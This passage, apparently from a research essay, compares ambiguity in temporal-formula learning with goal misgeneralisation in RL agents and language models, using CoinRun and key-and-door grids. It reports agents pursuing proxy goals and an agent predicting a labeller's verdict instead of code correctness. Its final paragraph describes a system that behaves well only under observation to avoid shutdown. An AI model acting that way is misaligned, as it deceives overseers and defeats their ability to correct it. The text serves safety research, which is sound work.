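| Formula | After 2 demonstrations | After 5 |
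|---|---|---|
| true | 18% | 1% |
| F key | 19% | 2% |
| F door | 19% | 2% |
| ¬door U key | 10% | 4% |
| F key ∧ F door | 6% | 3% |
| F(key ∧ F door) | 17% | 42% |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | 12% | 46% |

After both two and five demonstrations, the smallest formula is `true` and the tightest is the intended formula. After two demonstrations, `F key` and `F door` tie for most probable, at only 19% each. After five, the intended formula is the most probable.

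Choosing the most probable formula can also produce a verdict that has less than half of the total probability. After five demonstrations, the most probable formula rejects (door, key, door), but the formulas that accept this run have a combined probability of 50.5%. The single formula's verdict happens to be correct here, but it doesn't show how close the decision was.

The results also depend on which other formulas are in the class. If `X X door` is added, it becomes the most probable formula after two demonstrations, with a probability of 29%. There are then two tightest formulas, since neither `X X door` nor the intended formula is stronger than the other. The smallest formula is still `true`. If the learner keeps all consistent formulas, they now agree on four traces instead of six.

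The three rules also differ in whether later successes can correct the formulas they choose. If the tightest formula is too narrow, a later success can violate it and reveal the error. If the smallest formula is `true`, no success can do this, because every success satisfies it. The most probable formula can be too narrow or too broad. More successes can correct it even if they all satisfy it, as happened between two and five demonstrations, but the number needed depends on the prior.

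A learner could also return its chosen formula, the closest alternative, and a run that satisfies only one of them, so that someone who knows the task can choose between the two.

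## Does this ambiguity model goal misgeneralisation?

A neural network also ends up with one of several goals that fit its training, although that goal isn't written down. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one way an AI model can become misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if every reward in training was correct.

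Goal misgeneralisation is also different from incompetence. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the usual ways of improving generalisation can backfire, because an agent that predicts its surroundings better also plans better towards the wrong goal. Suppose a robot learned F door in a building where the door stays locked until someone takes the key. If the lock is later removed, a weak planner might still fetch the key first, but a better planner would go straight to the door.

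### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which also ends the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, while still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

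Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the table-setting experiments), Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests it had been hitting the coin by accident. When they varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

In temporal logic, the two goals are F coin and F end. They agree on every training level because the coin is at the end. If the coin is in the middle, a run that goes straight to it satisfies only F coin, and a run that skips it satisfies only F end.

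Similarly, in the key-and-door example, a learner that settles on F door is never wrong while the door is locked. Once the door is unlocked, F door accepts 19 traces, but 13 of them violate the intended formula because the door opens before anyone has taken the key.

A robot that enters the corridor from the west and takes the shortest route would walk straight to the door and fail every time, so 13 out of 19 is not the robot's failure rate.

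The two examples differ in what would correct the learner. F end is not weaker than F coin, so a single successful run to a coin in the middle of a level refutes F end. F door is weaker than the intended formula, so refuting it requires a failed run or an assumption about the demonstrator's effort. An agent learning from rewards can produce such a failure itself by opening an unlocked door without the key and receiving no reward.

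### Cases with and without neural networks

Rohin Shah and colleagues collected further cases, four of which are in this table.

| Setting | Intended goal | Goal pursued | What exposed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with apples, shields and monsters | collect apples, avoid monsters | collect apples and shields | longer runs, in which the monsters were all dead |
| Grid with trees that regrow | chop trees sustainably | chop trees as fast as possible | the agent became good at chopping |
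| Coloured spheres in a 3D world | visit the spheres in the right order | follow the partner | a partner that took a wrong order |
| Language model doing sums | ask only for unknown values | ask at least one question first | sums with no unknown values |

In the last case, the language model Gopher responded to "6 + 2" by asking what 6 was. The researchers designed many of the cases to produce the failure, so the collection doesn't show how common the failure is.

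They also describe a case without a neural network, which is much closer to learning a formula. An assistant watches Alice book two flights and searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her choices. Both times, she takes the only non-stop flight, which happens to leave at night. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices equally well, but an assistant that uses them prefers expensive night flights. Given a new list, it books the flight Alice would like least.

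Their definition applies to any learning system. It requires that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but that its behaviour there fits some other goal. For the flight assistant, they count changing the weights as a little tuning. If replacing a formula counts too, then a planner that learned F door in a building where the door was locked, and skips the key in a building where it is unlocked, meets the definition, so it is a case of goal misgeneralisation as well as a model of it. It is harder to say how much we can learn about neural networks from such a simple case.

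### The comparison in print

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with the ambiguity of inferring a reward from behaviour. They cite Amin and Singh, who call this ambiguity "experimental" when changing the environment can resolve it. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation can arise in the same way, when an agent doesn't encounter the situations that distinguish two goals until after training.

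In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under all the conditions used in training. They prove that if the objectives differ substantially under other conditions, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. The result does not establish how likely this is.

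Environment-equivalent formulas, which agree on every run an environment allows, are ambiguous in this sense if an agent is rewarded for satisfying them. The definition also covers goals that differ only on runs no efficient agent would make. For an agent that enters the unlocked corridor from the east, F key ∧ F door and the intended formula are two such goals.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between goal misgeneralisation and ambiguity in learning temporal formulas. The main argument for the comparison is that both problems have the same structure. Several goals fit the training data, something built into the learner favours one of them, and a change of environment reveals which. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that the goal an agent learns depends mostly on the biases of the network and the training algorithm.

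An agent still needs such a bias even if it sees the new environment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin. ACE first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information. From the second set of levels, it could learn that the coin and the end are different things, but not which one earns the reward, so its algorithm must have favoured the coin in some way.

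### What a network prefers

The designers of a formula learner choose its hypothesis class and its preference, such as for the smallest formula or the tightest. Researchers have to discover a network's preference by experiment, and the results can conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour.

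Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also trained agents on images of mazes with the same algorithm, but much more systematically. Each of 108 agents learned to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and was then tested on 276 pairs of objects. Agents trained on two goals in turn still valued features of the first goal after learning the second.

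They also built a simple model with 57 parameters that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. A network's preference is therefore partly predictable, at least after someone has trained many similar networks. However, the study covered one kind of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

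Many formula learners don't depend on history in this way. A learner that keeps every consistent formula ends up with the same set whatever order the demonstrations come in.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

Anyone reading the formula F door can see that it omits the key, but a network's goal has to be inferred from its behaviour, and the network may not have a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic in their CoinRun agent were inconsistent. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when they made the wall permeable, the actor, which chose the moves, took the agent through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore described the actor better than "reach the wall", although the two had been indistinguishable in training. F end itself only approximates what the agent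 had learned.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grids with a key and a door. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

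The formula F goal describes nearly all of these runs, but it leaves out the model's tendency to pick up the key. An LTLf formula could require or forbid picking up the key, but it can't express picking it up 17% of the time. The test also doesn't show whether the model learned this tendency from examples in which keys mattered.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's goal. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and recovered from it a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. This is evidence about the goal's location as the model represents it and about the planned route, but it is far from a readable rule for what counts as success.

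### Failures that do not correct the goal

The formula learners discussed earlier are often given only successes, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning also makes mistakes and receives low reward for them. These mistakes help distinguish the two goals only if the agent achieves one but not the other. In CoinRun, an agent that hits an obstacle early in a training level fails at both F coin and F end. Failures in the locked building are similarly uninformative.

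Networks can also keep a goal that the training data contradict. In the grid with monsters, the agent received reward for apples and never for shields, so its training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. But monsters were nearly always present during its short training runs, so an agent that always favoured shields did well enough. A learner that requires its formula to fit every labelled run would reject F door after one failure such as (door, –, –). In this respect, networks are more like the formula learners that tolerate some errors. They also resemble the driving networks that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on.

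*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses this kind of failure. Suppose 1% of the training buildings have unlocked doors, and the reward is 1 for doing the task correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that an agent pursues F door, succeeding in every locked building and failing in every unlocked one. Its average reward is 0.99. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

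They propose training against the worst case instead. An agent's regret in an environment is how much less reward it gets than the best possible agent would. An adversary looks for environments where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The F door agent has a regret of 1 in an unlocked building, so the adversary would keep choosing unlocked buildings until the agent learned to fetch the key. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum also gets within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mix of the environments considered.

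The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests, and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal only if this share was at least about 10% in two of the worlds, or 1% in the third. With the strongest adversary, which was given the best possible reward on each level, the mouse still learned the intended goal in all three worlds when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

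Without that knowledge, the adversary has to estimate regret from the best reward the agent has obtained so far. This estimate was unreliable in the keys-and-chests world, where agents rarely got a high reward by chance on the levels that mattered. The more flexible of the two adversaries did worse there than ordinary training.

The method also needs environments that separate the goals, and correct rewards in them. If the adversary can only move the furniture in a locked building, it will never expose F door as the wrong goal. If it can unlock the door, someone still has to know that opening it without the key is a failure. Friedl and colleagues give an example where this may be impossible, in which an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and the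 two goals differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### What experiments on formulas could teach

Researchers could use formulas to check a set of training environments before they train a network. They could list the goals they are worried about and find the pairs that no environment in the set separates. For CoinRun, the list might include reaching the coin, touching the end wall and moving as far right as possible. Placing the coin at random separates the first goal from the other two, but separating those two from each other takes something like the permeable wall. The check would cover only goals that the researchers thought to list and that the propositions can express.

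Experiments on formulas could also test ways of handling uncertainty. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree, though they warn that requiring unanimity may be too cautious. With formulas, researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the system defers unnecessarily and how often the models all agree on a wrong answer. For example, the consistent key-and-door formulas of size up to two all wrongly accept (–, door, key). A group of networks with the same bias could fail in the same way.

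Kasenberg and Scheutz propose inferring temporal formulas from an agent's behaviour as a readable description of it. If this method were applied to a CoinRun agent's successful training runs, F coin and F end would again both fit. Separating them would require runs on test levels, and the resulting formula would describe the agent's behaviour in those runs rather than the network's internal workings.

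One could test whether a formula learner's preference predicts a network's by training networks in the locked building and then unlocking the door. Networks that generalise like a learner that prefers small formulas would go straight to the door, while networks that generalise like one that looks for the tightest formula of size up to six would fetch the key first. Even if they fetched the key, they might not have learned the rule. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, the agents kept collecting keys they did not need. Removing the door, as Arghal and colleagues did, would help to distinguish a rule about the door from an attraction to keys.

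Experiments on formulas alone can't show how often networks misgeneralise, or which goal a large model will learn. They also can't settle the case that most worries Rohin Shah and colleagues, a system that behaves well in training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. A formula can express part of this behaviour, such as "if someone is watching throughout, do the task". If someone watches every training run, this formula agrees with the intended one on all of them. A learner that prefers small formulas would choose the intended formula because it is shorter, but that isn't evidence that a network would.
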